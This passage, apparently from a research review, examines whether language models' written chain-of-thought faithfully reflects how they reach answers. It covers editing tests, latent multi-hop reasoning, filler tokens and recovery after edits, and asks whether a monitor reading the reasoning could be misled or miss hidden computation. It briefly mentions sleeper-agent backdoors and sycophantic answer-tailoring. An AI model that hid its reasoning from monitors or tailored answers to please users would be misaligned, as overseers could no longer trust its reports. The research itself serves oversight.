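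Z's written reasoning would mislead someone monitoring the model on all 100 questions, while X's and Y's would not mislead them on any. But X could answer 70 of the questions without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read, which Y could not do.

### Which routes real models take

Bao and colleagues' interventions give some idea of how common the different routes are. They classified four models (two Llama 2 models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) on six tasks each:

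| Structure | Cases out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain (only the reasoning affects the answer) | 4 |
| Common cause (only the instruction does) | 5 |
| Full connection (both do) | 10 |
| Isolation (neither does) | 5 |

The reasoning had a detectable effect on the answer in 14 of the 24 cases, but it was the only detectable influence in just four. Neither Llama 2 model followed a causal chain on any task. These results support the concern that the question's wording, or something else outside the written steps, often helps determine the answer.

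The labels are less stable than they appear in the table. Bao and colleagues classed GPT-4 as a causal chain on the school word problems, while Fu and colleagues later classed it as isolation. Their labels for GPT-4 also differ on ProofWriter, a set of deductive logic problems, making two disagreements across the six tasks. One probable reason is that Bao and colleagues also used golden reasoning, in which the model receives a correct solution. A model that ignores random digits but improves when it receives a correct solution counts as using its reasoning in their study, but not in the later one. Bao and colleagues also left the five cases of isolation out of their analysis because of isolation's complexity, remarking that the answer must then come directly from the question or be random. Those cases would have been among the most useful for explaining unchanged answers.

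Their most direct evidence comes from unedited reasoning in which a model made a mistake but still answered correctly. On addition problems, more than 60 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's incorrect chains and 74 per cent of GPT-4's ended in correct answers. For example, a model adding 625,126 and 542,611 might get a digit wrong in a written step and still give the correct answer, 1,167,737. Because the models wrote these mistakes themselves, unnatural inserted text can't explain the result. Some of the apparent mistakes may not be real, since GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted the equations from the reasoning and could have misread them. Two of the researchers checked the school word problems by hand and found no such mismatches for either model.

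A correct sum after incorrect steps shows that the answer did not come from those steps as written. The model might have calculated the sum digit by digit in its activations, much as its text describes, and made a mistake only when writing out the steps, or it might have used a quite different procedure. Bao and colleagues favour the view that such a model is explaining a belief it already holds about the answer, but the mismatch alone doesn't show how the model arrived at that belief.

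Prompting and training also affect how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and how much on the instruction. When Bao and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, the average effect of the reasoning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 0.208 to 0.251, and the effect of the instruction fell from 0.122 to 0.059. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, training on instructions reduced the effect of the reasoning from 0.204 to 0.179, and further training on human preferences reduced it to 0.138. A flip rate measured with one prompt or one version of a model may therefore not hold for another.

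### Why the score follows accuracy

Part of the close relationship that Bentham and colleagues found between accuracy and unchanged answers is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a share *a*₀ of multiple-choice questions correctly without reasoning and a share *a*₁ correctly with it. Both answers must then be correct on at least *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1 of the questions. Each question has one correct option, so the two answers agree on all of these, and the share of answers that change can be no larger than

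2 − *a*₀ − *a*₁.

In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ARC Easy was 96 per cent both with and without reasoning. Two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so at most about 8 per cent of the answers could have changed, however the model used its reasoning. On AQuA, accuracy was far lower, and the same calculation sets no limit. A low rate of changed answers on an easy task therefore shows little more than that the model usually answers correctly.

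Bentham and colleagues also suggest that a more capable model's parameters may store the information contained in its reasoning steps, and that the model may use this information to predict the answer even when it isn't asked to write the steps out. This mechanism, the fourth explanation in the table of unchanged answers, would make a model both more accurate and less dependent on its written steps.

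Bentham and colleagues doubt that greater accuracy should automatically count as less faithfulness. Capable models often write reasoning that people find convincing. If that reasoning is unfaithful whenever the models do well, they must solve every task they are good at by some method unlike the human-looking one they write down. Bentham and colleagues consider that too strong a conclusion to draw from how often answers change. They propose locating the parameters that store each reasoning step, altering them, and comparing the effect on the answer with the effect of altering random parameters. Ana Marasović, one of these researchers, later worked with Tutek on a method of this general kind.

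### Is self-consistency necessary for faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that editing tests do not examine the model's internal workings. They call the self-consistency that these tests measure "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness".

In one example, a model correctly reasons that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and an experimenter changes the 6 to an 8. If the model still answers 6, the test counts its reasoning as unfaithful. But the model may have worked out 3! from the question. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that reasoning barely improved accuracy in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, so the test can't distinguish a model that is faithful to its reasoning from one that is faithful to the question. Reasoning did barely improve accuracy on most of the eight tasks, but AQuA was an exception.

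They give two reasons why consistency is not sufficient. First, a model might use different parameters to produce its answers and its explanations, yet still have learned to make them agree. Their extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a trigger sets off a concealed behaviour. Second, however many tests a model has passed, the next edit might expose an inconsistency. They compare this to a police officer who may have to question a suspect for hours before the suspect's story becomes inconsistent.

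To support their conceptual argument, Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The tests often disagreed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 4 per cent for truncation, 13 per cent for inserted mistakes, 25 per cent for filler and 67 per cent for paraphrase. This disagreement is weaker evidence than the conceptual argument, because the tests look for different failures and a model could reasonably pass one and fail another. The scores also varied widely between runs when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

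The claim that self-consistency is "necessary" for faithfulness is harder to defend, because it implies that every faithful explanation would pass the test. Model X is a counterexample. Its text correctly describes how it gets from the landmark to the currency, but it fails the test on 70 of the 100 questions because its answer stays the same after the deletion. X isn't inconsistent in the ordinary sense after a deletion, since "riel" contradicts nothing in the remaining text. If "Thailand" were inserted, "riel" would contradict the text, but the original explanation would be just as accurate.

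Parcalabescu and Frank say that a model could use the same parameters for its answer and its explanation and still contradict itself. If shared parameters are a sign that the two are connected, then inconsistent outputs don't prove that they are separate.

Bentham and colleagues make the narrower claim that the tests give a necessary condition for a model to behave faithfully *after* an intervention. This is easier to accept, because once the text names Thailand, a model that uses Cambodia internally is no longer working in the way its context describes. But the experimenter wrote the false sentence, so its mismatch with the model's computation isn't evidence that the model's own text was unfaithful.

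The other reply is that a chain of thought is implicitly presented as both a description of the model's steps and the means by which it reached its answer. X's text would then be misleading on any question that X could have answered without it. This standard seems too strict. The sentence "So the country is Cambodia" doesn't imply that the model had to write it down, and X may have used the text even if it could have answered without it. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a monitor could miss the reasoning altogether has good reason to test separately whether the model reached its answer through the text.

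Tutek and colleagues make a more specific objection than Parcalabescu and Frank. They call the editing set-up "inherently flawed" because the model may reconstruct a deleted step from its parameters. They accept that reconstructing deleted steps or following false text won't always determine the answer, but they claim that an experimenter can never rule either out without measuring how much the parameters contribute. They therefore intervene on the parameters themselves.

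The objection holds against a flip rate reported alone, since *u*, *r* and *e* are then all unknown. But a remedy doesn't have to alter the parameters. For instance, a direct answer gives some indication of what the question and parameters can produce without any reasoning text. Altering the parameters also doesn't remove the ambiguity entirely. Tutek and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have several valid ways to reach an answer, so that blocking one leaves the answer unchanged.

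### Self-consistency as an aim in itself

Even if editing tests measure only self-consistency, that may be worth knowing. Pres and colleagues argue that developers should both measure self-consistency and train models for it. They trace several familiar failures to judging each output separately. For example, a model that adjusts its answers to please the user may look sensible in every conversation, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers it gave to users with different opinions.

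Their proposal scores groups of outputs together. A consistency function gives 0 if the outputs stand in the required relation to each other and −1 if they don't, and training then favours higher scores. They treat the tests by Lanham and colleagues as one form of self-consistency among many. In their own form for chains of thought, the experimenter edits the question rather than the reasoning, altering a factor that the model's reasoning named as decisive, and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the model wrote that the country determines the currency, replacing Angkor Wat with the Colosseum in the question should change its answer from "riel" to "euro".

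Such a test is useful in practice whatever is happening inside the model. People often read an explanation to predict what a system will do in similar cases, and the test measures how well the explanation helps them do that. It often needs no answer key. Pres and colleagues argue that a model that could explain its behaviour consistently would be easier to audit, and that this could justify some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses. Their paper is a position paper, so these benefits are predictions, not experimental results.

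A model can satisfy a consistency rule in useless ways, much as GPT-2 passed the paraphrasing test, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness and accuracy. They cite work in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, and warn that people who judge consistency from written explanations can be misled by persuasive ones. They add that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.

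If Model Z associates the Colosseum with the euro as strongly as it associates Angkor Wat with the riel, it passes the test of changing the landmark without identifying a country. Training might also teach Z to answer "baht" whenever the text contains an inserted "Thailand". Its flip rate under inserted errors would then rise, but it could still use the same association on unedited questions.

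## How a model can recompute a deleted step internally

If a researcher deletes "So the country is Cambodia" and the model still answers "riel", the model may have worked out the country again in its hidden activations. Answering the question "What is the official currency of the country where Angkor Wat stands?" takes two lookups, or hops, first from the temple to Cambodia and then from Cambodia to the riel. Cambodia is called the bridge entity because it links the two facts and the question never names it.

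A network could make both hops in a single pass. When it processes the words "Angkor Wat", its early layers retrieve the temple's country, so the activations at that position represent Cambodia as well as the temple. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The later layers then retrieve Cambodia's currency. The information passes through each layer only once, so the second hop can use only the layers that remain after the first.

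### Looking for the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, work out an unstated intermediate step internally. They built 45,595 prompts from pairs of facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The unstated step, called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

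To detect the first hop, the researchers used the logit lens, which takes the activations from an earlier layer and applies the calculation that normally follows the last layer, giving a probability for every token. They measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Then they changed the song to "Thriller", which has a different singer. If the model identifies the singer internally, the probability should be higher with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". At the best layer, it was higher for 71 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, against 50 per cent by chance.

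A model could represent Stevie Wonder without using him to find the answer. To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the activations in the direction that made his name more probable and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did for 64 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 61 per cent in the largest, where chance would again give 50 per cent. Unlike the first hop, the second therefore did not improve with model size.

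In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Yang and colleagues consider this moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning. But if the tests were unrelated, their separate success rates of 71 and 64 per cent would lead both to succeed about 45 per cent of the time, so the combined figure adds almost no information. The results varied with the kind of fact. For 12 of the 52 kinds, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64 per cent of prompts. Prompts for the national anthem of a country identified by its president were among the stronger kinds.

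### When the second hop starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined why models fail on two-hop questions even when they can recall both facts. They studied six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. One query is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

The researchers read the activations with Patchscopes, which copies them from one position into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions. If the model continues that prompt by describing John Lennon, the copied activations must have represented him. For correctly answered queries, the researchers recovered the bridge entity from the last word of the song's title in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the answer from the last word of the query in 71 to 86 per cent. In the 40-layer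 Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the averages were 27 and 31. Where they did not find the bridge entity, the model may have reached the answer another way, or the method may have missed it.

Biran and colleagues suggest that a model fails when it completes the first hop so late that the remaining layers lack the knowledge for the second. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so the model went through the layers in between a second time. For between 32 and 66 per cent of the failed queries, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. This range is optimistic, because a 32-layer model offers 496 such choices and some may work by luck. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since on failed queries the bridge entity appeared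 later than usual in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two.

If the explanation is right, it also suggests why a written step can help with such a short question. Once the model has written "Cambodia", the word enters the network at the first layer, and the model can use every layer to find the currency. Deleting the word removes this second pass through the layers. The answer should then stay the same if the model can complete both hops in one pass, and change if it can't.

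### Shortcuts from the question to the answer

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without making either hop, for example by associating Angkor Wat directly with the riel. Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases by testing each model on two shortened versions of each query. For the currency question, these would be "The official currency of the country is" and "The official currency of Angkor Wat is". If a model still answered "riel" to either, they would drop the query for that model. The filter removed 10 to 14 per cent of their 82,020 queries.

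The filter probably makes errors in both directions. A model could still find Cambodia when "the country" is removed from the question, since temples don't have currencies, and the filter would discard real two-hop reasoning. The filter would also miss an association that produces the answer only when the full wording is present.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues used a stricter rule in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded queries whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The Angkor Wat question would almost certainly be excluded, as would many other familiar example questions.

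Invented facts allow a better-controlled test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. Suppose a model learns that an imaginary temple stands in Cambodia. No earlier text can have linked that temple to the riel, so a model that names the right currency without writing out any reasoning must have combined the two facts internally. The models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real, but they failed when both were invented. Models can therefore do latent two-hop reasoning, but a model may know two facts and still be unable to combine them without writing out the steps.

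### Training written steps into the network

Training can also teach a model to answer without writing steps that it used to write. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models trained to write out their working before the answer, such as 48 + 360 before 408 for 12 × 34. They then continued training while removing the working from the training examples one token at a time, starting with the first, until only the question and answer were left.

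If the working has *m* tokens, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, and the researchers have removed the first *s*, training minimises

−log p(*A*, *c*ₛ₊₁, …, *c*ₘ | *Q*, θ).

The model learns to write the full chain of thought at *s* = 0 and to give the answer directly at *s* = *m*. Removing tokens gradually matters because the model has to make up for only a few missing tokens at a time. When the researchers removed tokens twice as fast on seven-digit multiplication, the results were worse.

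| Task and model | Trained on answers only (%) | Steps gradually removed (%) | Steps written out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| School word problems, GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| School word problems, Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| School word problems, Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Written working for nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens, and one of the smallest GPT-2 models learned to multiply without writing any of them. Word problems were much harder to internalise, and Phi-3 barely benefited from the training. The results show that training on the steps improved the direct answers, but not that the network still carries out those steps. Training rewarded only the right output, so the network may have found another procedure.

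*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng and others, 2023) describes an earlier method that trains a second network to predict the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. GPT-2 Small answered only 10 per cent of five-digit multiplication problems correctly with this method. *SIM-CoT* (2025) lists several later approaches, some of which change the network's architecture or have the model produce a series of hidden states instead of words.

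Partly internalised reasoning may be the most relevant case for editing tests. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps internally. A version that did some of them internally still got more than 70 per cent of the answers right, and was four times as fast as one that wrote out every step. Such a model writes only the later steps, so its text leaves out the beginning of the computation even if every written step is accurate and necessary for the answer.

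### What current models can do without writing

The models that Yang, Biran and their colleagues tested in 2024 are now old. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) gives more recent figures for 13 models. It tested them on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99, in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. The prompt contained ten examples with answers but no working, and told the model to answer immediately. A second condition added the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler between each question and its answer.

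| Model | Arithmetic, direct (%) | Arithmetic, with filler (%) | Multiplication, direct (%) | Multiplication, with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
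| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

For most models, the researchers ensured a direct answer by starting the reply with "Answer:". The providers of the three models with an asterisk don't allow this, so those models could write reasoning first, and the researchers discarded the replies in which they did. The replies they kept may be mainly to the easier problems. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write out the filler before answering, about 90 per cent of its arithmetic replies contained reasoning, so its apparent gain of 30 points is not good evidence. The same problem inflated Claude Opus 4.5's score to 67 per cent. The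 score fell to about 58 per cent when the researchers supplied "Answer:".

GPT-5.5's scores are the most striking in the table, and they need independent confirmation. GPT-5.2 got 23 per cent on the same arithmetic. GPT-5.5 may have improved that much, but it could also have reasoned where the researchers couldn't see it. They turned reasoning off through a setting on the service they used to reach the models, and because they couldn't control the reply, they had no second safeguard against hidden reasoning.

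Even the unstarred figures depend on how a provider runs the model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 per cent on multiplication through the online service but 90.6 per cent on the researchers' own machines. On arithmetic it scored 18.9 per cent online and 0.9 per cent locally.

Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on another. Qwen3.5-397B multiplies almost perfectly without writing out its working, but fails most of the nested arithmetic. A researcher who wants to know whether a model could have recomputed a deleted step therefore needs to test the same version of the model on the same questions, with no written working. Baherwani and colleagues also report that the ability declines quickly as problems grow. Most models solve more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications directly, but frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones unless they write out the working.

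*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) gives results for two large open models on factual questions. One task asks for a letter in a name that the model has to find first, such as the final letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. Without writing anything before answering, DeepSeek V3 was correct 61 per cent of the time and Kimi K2 69 per cent. Longer chains of facts are harder. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found in 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 per cent of three-hop questions directly.

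### Filler tokens after 2023

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots in place of reasoning did not help their model. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit either, but warns against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

Some newer models do benefit. In Greenblatt's experiment, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent. Brauer and colleagues found gains of varying size on four tasks:

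| Example question | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without and with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A short system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Only some models have this ability. Among the 13 models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, counting tokens clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on arithmetic, but made no difference for Qwen3-235B on either task. Filler also helps little or not at all when it comes before the question. This is expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem, because its computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones.

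Newer models may not be the only reason the 2026 results differ from those of 2023. Both 2026 studies gave the model solved examples that contained filler. In one comparison on Qwen3-235B, 13 of 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt had two. The tasks also changed, from mostly standard multiple-choice questions in 2023 to short problems with clearly separate steps in 2026. Neither 2026 paper repeats the original tasks, so the 2023 result still stands for the model and prompts that produced it.

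Brauer and colleagues looked inside the models to check whether they compute at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers with ten filler dots before the answer, the logit lens shows one number at the first few dots, the other at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answers wrongly, both numbers still appear but the sum doesn't, so the model has retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

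The researchers also tested whether the answer depends on the information stored at the dots. As a model processes a text, it caches values computed from the activations at each position and uses them when processing later positions. They copied the cached values at the dots from one question into another question that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The values at the dots therefore carried information about the question they came from.

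Baherwani and colleagues found that on multiplication without solved examples, using counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when they prevented the filler from drawing on any earlier text. The model can't use such filler to work on the question, so this gain must have another cause, perhaps a change in positions or in how the model distributes its attention. The gain is small beside DeepSeek V3's 30 points on the equations, and filler could help different models for different reasons. The researchers also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, but neither method produced a lasting benefit.

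Replacing reasoning with dots removes the words but leaves the model extra positions to compute in, so the answer may stay the same even if deleting the reasoning would have changed it. Irrelevant sentences left in an edited chain might help in the same way, but Baherwani and colleagues did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler.

The equation task also suggests that a model can compute the same value in different ways. When DeepSeek V3 writes out its steps, each intermediate value becomes readable in the activations just before the model writes it. When the model answers directly, the values appear at the answer position one after another, from earlier to later layers. So if the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model may have computed it differently than it did the first time. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers a single task.

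### Deleting words and blocking attention to them

Most of the editing tests change the text and have the model process the edited version from the beginning, so no activations computed from the deleted words remain. Any test that only sends and receives text, such as Basu and Chakraborty's, works this way. If the model still uses Cambodia, it must have got it from its parameters, the question or the remaining text.

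A researcher with access to the network can instead leave the words in place and block attention to them (masking). Suppose the chain reads "Angkor Wat is in Cambodia. Now for the currency", and the researcher blocks the answer position from attending to the first sentence. The model processed "Now for the currency" after "Cambodia", so the activations at those words may represent Cambodia even though the words name no country, and the answer position can still read them. If the answer remains "riel", that doesn't show that the model recomputed the country.

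The transplants between rows of dots show that this carrying happens, since the dots held information from an earlier question. Biran and colleagues likewise recovered the bridge entity from the last word of a query in 25 to 75 per cent of cases, although that word was unrelated to the entity. Some systems use this effect deliberately. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes "gist tokens", which a model learns to use as a compact store for a longer text, so that it can later reuse their activations instead of the text.

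To make masking nearly equivalent to deletion, a researcher has to block every later position, in every layer, from attending to the chosen words. Blocking only the answer position still lets information from those words reach the answer through the positions in between, and blocking only some layers lets it move through the others. Removing a sentence from the cache but keeping the entries for the text after it causes the same problem, because those entries were computed with the sentence present. Even complete masking differs slightly from deletion, since the remaining tokens keep their old positions.

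For the same reason, an answer can depend on a passage that gets little attention. Brauer and colleagues found that in DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question without filler. With dots in between, this fell to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, while 13 to 18 per cent went to the dots. The model still needed the question but got much of its content through the dots.

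## Recovery written out after an edit

When a researcher cuts a chain of thought short and asks for an immediate answer, the model can rebuild the missing step only in its hidden activations. If the model can keep writing, it can also restore the step in the text. For example, suppose the question is which currency is used in the country where Angkor Wat is located, and a researcher inserts "So the country is Thailand" into the reasoning. The model might write "Wait, Angkor Wat is in Cambodia, and Cambodia uses the riel" and then answer "riel". A test that compares only answers would suggest that the reasoning made no difference, even though the model corrected the error in its written reasoning.

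Once the model continues from the edited reasoning *C*′, its answer also depends on a new stretch of text, *N*:

*N* from p(*N* | *Q*, *C*′, θ), then *A* from p(*A* | *Q*, *C*′, *N*, θ).

If the model restores Cambodia in *N*, its answer can stay the same even if it depends entirely on written reasoning. An unchanged answer therefore does not necessarily involve latent reasoning. Two of the four tests by Lanham and colleagues, inserting a mistake and paraphrasing, let the model continue its reasoning after the edit.

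### How often reasoning models recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They started from each model's own correct chain and cut it at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length. At the cut they made one of seven edits, and they discarded everything after it. The same model then continued eight times from each edited chain, which gave about 2.9 million continuations in all.

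| Edit at the cut | Median change in length (%) |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +6 |
| Paraphrase the whole chain up to the cut | −37 |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +18 |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +158 |
| Add a wrong step | +16 |
| Add an invented mathematical fact | +20 |
| Replace the last step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +35 |

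The right-hand column shows the length of each chain, excluding the inserted text, compared with the original. Each figure is the median of the nine models' averages.

The main score, majority robustness, is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the correct answer. It was close to 100 per cent for most models and edits. Early edits did more harm than late ones, probably because they leave the model with less of its own correct work. Larger models generally recovered better. In one comparison at the 30 per cent point, majority robustness was 65 per cent for the smallest model (a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters), 94 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 99 per cent for QwQ-32B.

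Recovery depends much more on the model that continues than on the text it continues from. When von Recum and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the smallest model's edited chains, it still reached 97 per cent. The smallest model reached only 67 per cent on QwQ's chains, barely more than on its own chains. The gap widened when the models were given several wrong steps in a row, each followed by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B still answered 99 per cent correctly after five such steps, while the smallest model fell from 63 per cent after one to 46 per cent after five.

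In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The number is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine into the chain of thought. The 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the relation stated in the problem. So the written reasoning shows the model getting the missing content from the question.

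### Why the problems matter

The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, which left 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They argue that any errors must then come from the edits, but one earlier success doesn't guarantee this. A model that solves a problem half the time could easily have passed the filter. If its chances stayed the same after the cut, it would get at least five of eight continuations right only 36 per cent of the time, even without an edit. Some of the smallest model's failures may therefore not be caused by the edits. Continuing from the same cut with nothing changed would give a fairer baseline than assuming that an unedited chain always succeeds.

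For the large models, the filter has the opposite effect. A problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is easy for one with 32 billion, which can start again from the question. Near-perfect recovery then shows that the model could solve the problem a second time, but not how much the original answer depended on the edited step or what would happen on a problem at the limit of the model's ability.

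The score also counts correct final answers whether or not the model wrote a correction, and models differ in how often they write one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into school word problems. Distilled R1 models corrected the errors in their reasoning less than 6 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-4B did so 43 per cent of the time.

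Models recover much less well when the inserted text replaces all of their own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started the thinking of five distilled R1 models with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the original question. All four lowered accuracy. When the unrelated reasoning was short, larger models recovered less well than smaller ones because they were more likely to continue with the new topic. Most of the models could identify unrelated reasoning as unhelpful when asked to classify it, but they did not always abandon it when it appeared in their own thinking.

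Different test conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and kept the correct reasoning before it, on problems the models were known to solve. Yang, Lee and colleagues kept none of the model's own reasoning and included hard competition mathematics. In von Recum's experiments, unrelated reasoning near the start also made recovery less reliable. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after such an edit at the 10 per cent point raised majority robustness by an average of 20.5 points, so it must have been below 80 per cent beforehand, well short of near-perfect.

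### Doubt and style

After most edits, the models wrote more sentences that questioned what came before, such as "Wait, no" or "let me get back on track". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the next 20 sentences. In unedited chains, it labelled 15.3 per cent of sentences as expressing doubt. The share rose sharply after irrelevant or false insertions, rose less after a correct step from another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The absolute figures are uncertain because the classifier gave the same label to 12 per cent of a set of sentences that expressed no doubt.

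Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that ended correctly, and the researchers call it an important recovery mechanism. Their experiment with "Wait" supports a narrower claim, since the word helped greatly when the model had been led onto another topic but raised majority robustness by about one point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact. Those gains may be small partly because most models already recovered from these edits, which left little room to improve.

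Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on doubt. Only 6.8 per cent of the sentences in the paraphrased chains expressed doubt, as did 7.6 per cent of the sentences the models wrote next. The chains also became 22 to 62 per cent shorter in seven of the nine models. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems more consistently than any of the other six edits. The researchers' explanation is that paraphrasing removes the hedges and self-corrections, so the model continues in the same confident style and stops checking its work.

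This complicates the paraphrase test that Lanham and colleagues used to look for information hidden in the wording. A fall in accuracy after rewording would normally suggest hidden information, but a model might do worse simply because it has lost its habit of checking. The paraphrase may also have lost content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased chains from each subject with the originals and judged 93 of the mathematics paraphrases to be equivalent. Paraphrasing also changed the entire chain up to the cut, while the other edits changed one step, so the fall in accuracy can't all be attributed to style.

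The extra length shows that a model can do a lot of new work after an edit even when its answer doesn't change. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the median model's chain. But not all of the added text is recovery. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after another model had added a correct step, so the interruption alone may have made it start over.

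### Keeping a deleted idea out of the text

If a model restates a deleted sentence two lines later, we learn little about the effect of the sentence's content by comparing the model's answers before and after the deletion. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling, in which they cut the chain of thought at a sentence and have the model write the rest again many times. Each chain is one draw from a distribution of possible chains, and they argue that a single draw is not enough to establish what caused an answer.

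They begin with the importance score that Bogdan and colleagues introduced for mathematics. Let *S*ᵢ be the sentence at position *i*, and *A* the answer when the model continues with it in place. Let *T*ᵢ be the sentence the model writes there after resampling, and *A*′ the answer that follows. The symbol ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning, as judged by comparing numerical representations of them. Then

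importance(*S*ᵢ) = D[p(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ p(*A*)].

In words, the score measures how far the answers move when the model writes something different at that point. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

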